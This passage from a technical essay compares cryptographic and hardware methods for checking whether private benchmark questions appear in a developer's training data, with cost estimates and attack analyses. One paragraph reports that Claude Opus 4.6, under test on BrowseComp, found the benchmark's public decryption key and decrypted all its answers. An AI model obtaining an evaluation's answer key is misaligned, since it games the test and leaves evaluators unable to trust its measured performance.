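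A query limit works less well for training data, because an honest scan of the running case needs 10¹³ queries. An attacker needs only 1.6 million queries to extend one phrase into a 40-word question, so no limit that permits the scan would stop the attack. The owner would do better to withhold the fingerprint list from the developer and reveal only which documents pass the threshold.

A third party has to compare the developer's fingerprints with the list, because an owner who did it could use the key to test guesses about the developer's text. SecureDNA gives the comparison to a separate database and splits the key among several servers, so a thief would have to break into, for example, three of five to steal it. Limits on queries depend on knowing who is asking. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) found that a weakness in how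 the system identifies its users could let someone get around the limits.

The computing cost is high. SecureDNA's client software processes about 1,100 DNA letters per second per core, and its key servers process 4,400 per second on four cores. If an n-gram takes about as much work as a letter, scanning the corpus would take some five million core-hours and cost $250,000 at five cents per core-hour. This is probably an overestimate, because the software hashes several pieces for each letter. Sending 32 bytes each way per n-gram would also create 640 terabytes of traffic, 16 times the size of the corpus. For a purchased dataset of 60 billion tokens, the same rates give a cost of about $1,500 and 3.8 terabytes of traffic, which seems reasonable.

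### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. One way is to run a whole list through an oblivious pseudorandom function. The developer obtains fingerprints for its n-grams, the owner sends the benchmark's fingerprints, and the developer compares the two sets.

Recent protocols process entries in bulk and are much faster than separate queries. Raghuraman and Rindal (2022), in *Blazing Fast PSI from Improved OKVS and Subfield VOLE*, compared lists of about a million entries in 0.37 seconds and sent 187 bits per entry. If time and traffic grow in proportion to the number of entries, a million batches of ten million n-grams each would take about 980 hours and 234 terabytes of traffic. A large developer could manage this, especially after removing repeated n-grams.

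That speed assumes both sides follow the rules. An earlier protocol, from Rindal and Schoppmann's *VOLE-PSI*, also protects against cheating during the exchange and took 6.2 seconds for lists of the same size. Neither protocol can stop a developer from entering guesses in place of training text. A batch of ten million entries can hold enough guesses to extend 200 phrases by one word each, so after 32 batches the developer could have 200 complete questions. The owner could reduce the risk by withholding all results until the last batch arrives, or by using a variant that reveals only whether a document passes the threshold.

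### Trusted environments

A trusted environment, or secure enclave, is a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the machine's operator can't read it. The processor also signs a hash of the running software. The owner and the developer both check this signature, then the owner sends in the benchmark and the developer sends in the corpus over encrypted connections. The program compares the texts, outputs the list of matching documents and deletes everything else. Because it has the full text, it can discard hash collisions and could also run an embedding search for paraphrases.

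AI evaluators have used enclaves for a related task, testing private models on private questions. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and reported a computing overhead below 5%. In tests by Rajore and colleagues, an enclave slowed Llama 2 by about 1% and a much smaller model by 18%. They also tried secure multi-party computation, which hides both sides' data using cryptography alone. It made Llama 2 about 230 times slower and needed 199 terabytes of traffic for 5,153 samples.

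The weakness of an enclave is that it requires trust in the hardware and whoever runs it. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker conspire. In their test, however, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped verify the signature. The benchmark's side also accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the model's code. A contamination check would be easier to inspect because its program could be short and open-source.

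Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server can break the protection with less than $1,000 of equipment. They extracted signing keys from fully updated machines that used the same Intel technology as the Gemini test, and could then forge proof that software was running in an enclave. Intel replied, in a response also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), that the technology is still not meant to prevent such physical attacks. The benchmark owner therefore has to trust whoever physically controls the machine, so a developer's own data centre would be a bad place to run the check.

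| Method | Approximate cost for 10¹³ n-grams | Trust required |
|---|---|---|
| Keyed hash | 111 core-hours | Developer trusts the owner with the corpus |
| Oblivious pseudorandom function | 5 million core-hours, 640 TB of traffic | Separate servers don't conspire, and query limits hold |
| Private set intersection | 980 hours, 234 TB of traffic | Developer enters real training text |
| Trusted environment | Ordinary scan plus a few per cent | Chip maker and whoever controls the machine |

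All four also depend on the developer submitting the whole corpus. None can reveal a dataset that the developer leaves out.

### Publishing fingerprints of the corpus instead

The developer could publish fingerprints of the training data and let benchmark owners search them privately. Marone and Van Durme built a Bloom filter for this purpose from the Pile, a public text corpus. It stores non-overlapping 50-character pieces, which makes the text harder to reconstruct. The filter is 27 GB, about 3% of the size of the data, so one for a 40-terabyte corpus would need about 1.2 terabytes.

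A benchmark owner slides a 50-character window along each question and looks up the text at every position. A copied question of 230 characters would produce at least three matches exactly 50 characters apart, which would rarely happen by chance. The questions never leave the owner's computer.

*StarCoder* (2023) describes a programming model whose developers released a 26 GB filter of its training data. In *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), researchers used the same kind of tool to search a later corpus for code snippets. Releasing such a filter may be the best option for a private benchmark if the model's developer is willing, though outsiders can then use it to test guesses about the training data.

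### Encrypting or withholding test data

Other proposals try to keep benchmarks out of training data. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) recommends publishing test data in encrypted form with the key beside it. Web crawlers then collect only encrypted text, while any researcher can still read the questions. *BetterBench* (2024) accepts either encryption or a canary string, a unique marker that developers can search for. A canary reveals nothing about the questions, but a supplier can delete it.

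Jacovi and colleagues assume that everyone involved wants clean tests, and a published key does not protect a benchmark from anyone who does not. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the web-search benchmark BrowseComp while being tested on it. According to The Decoder, the model found the key in public code and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

Withholding the answers only partly protects a benchmark, because crawlers can still collect the questions and someone else may answer them. Jacovi and colleagues also advise against sending private questions to a company that won't promise to keep them out of training.

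### Proving when a benchmark was fixed

An owner may also publish a digest, called a *commitment*, to prove later that the benchmark existed on a certain date and hasn't changed since. The owner adds a long random salt to the benchmark file, publishes the SHA-256 digest of the two together, and keeps the file and salt secret. After the evaluation, the owner reveals both, and anyone can recompute the digest. The secret salt prevents guessing until then, but it also makes the digest useless for finding copies.

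A commitment needs collision resistance because the owner writes the file and might cheat. With a 64-bit hash, an owner could prepare an easy and a hard version of the benchmark with the same digest in a few seconds, then reveal whichever suited the results. A full SHA-256 digest prevents this. An owner could still commit to several benchmarks and reveal only one, so the owner should announce in advance which digest belongs to which evaluation.

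Rajore and colleagues suggest a separate commitment for each item, so that an auditor can check the quality of a private benchmark. The auditor picks 100 items at random and the owner opens only those, so the rest stay secret. The commitments prevent the owner from replacing any item after learning which ones the auditor chose. If fewer than 95% of all the items are good, the chance that all 100 pass is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.
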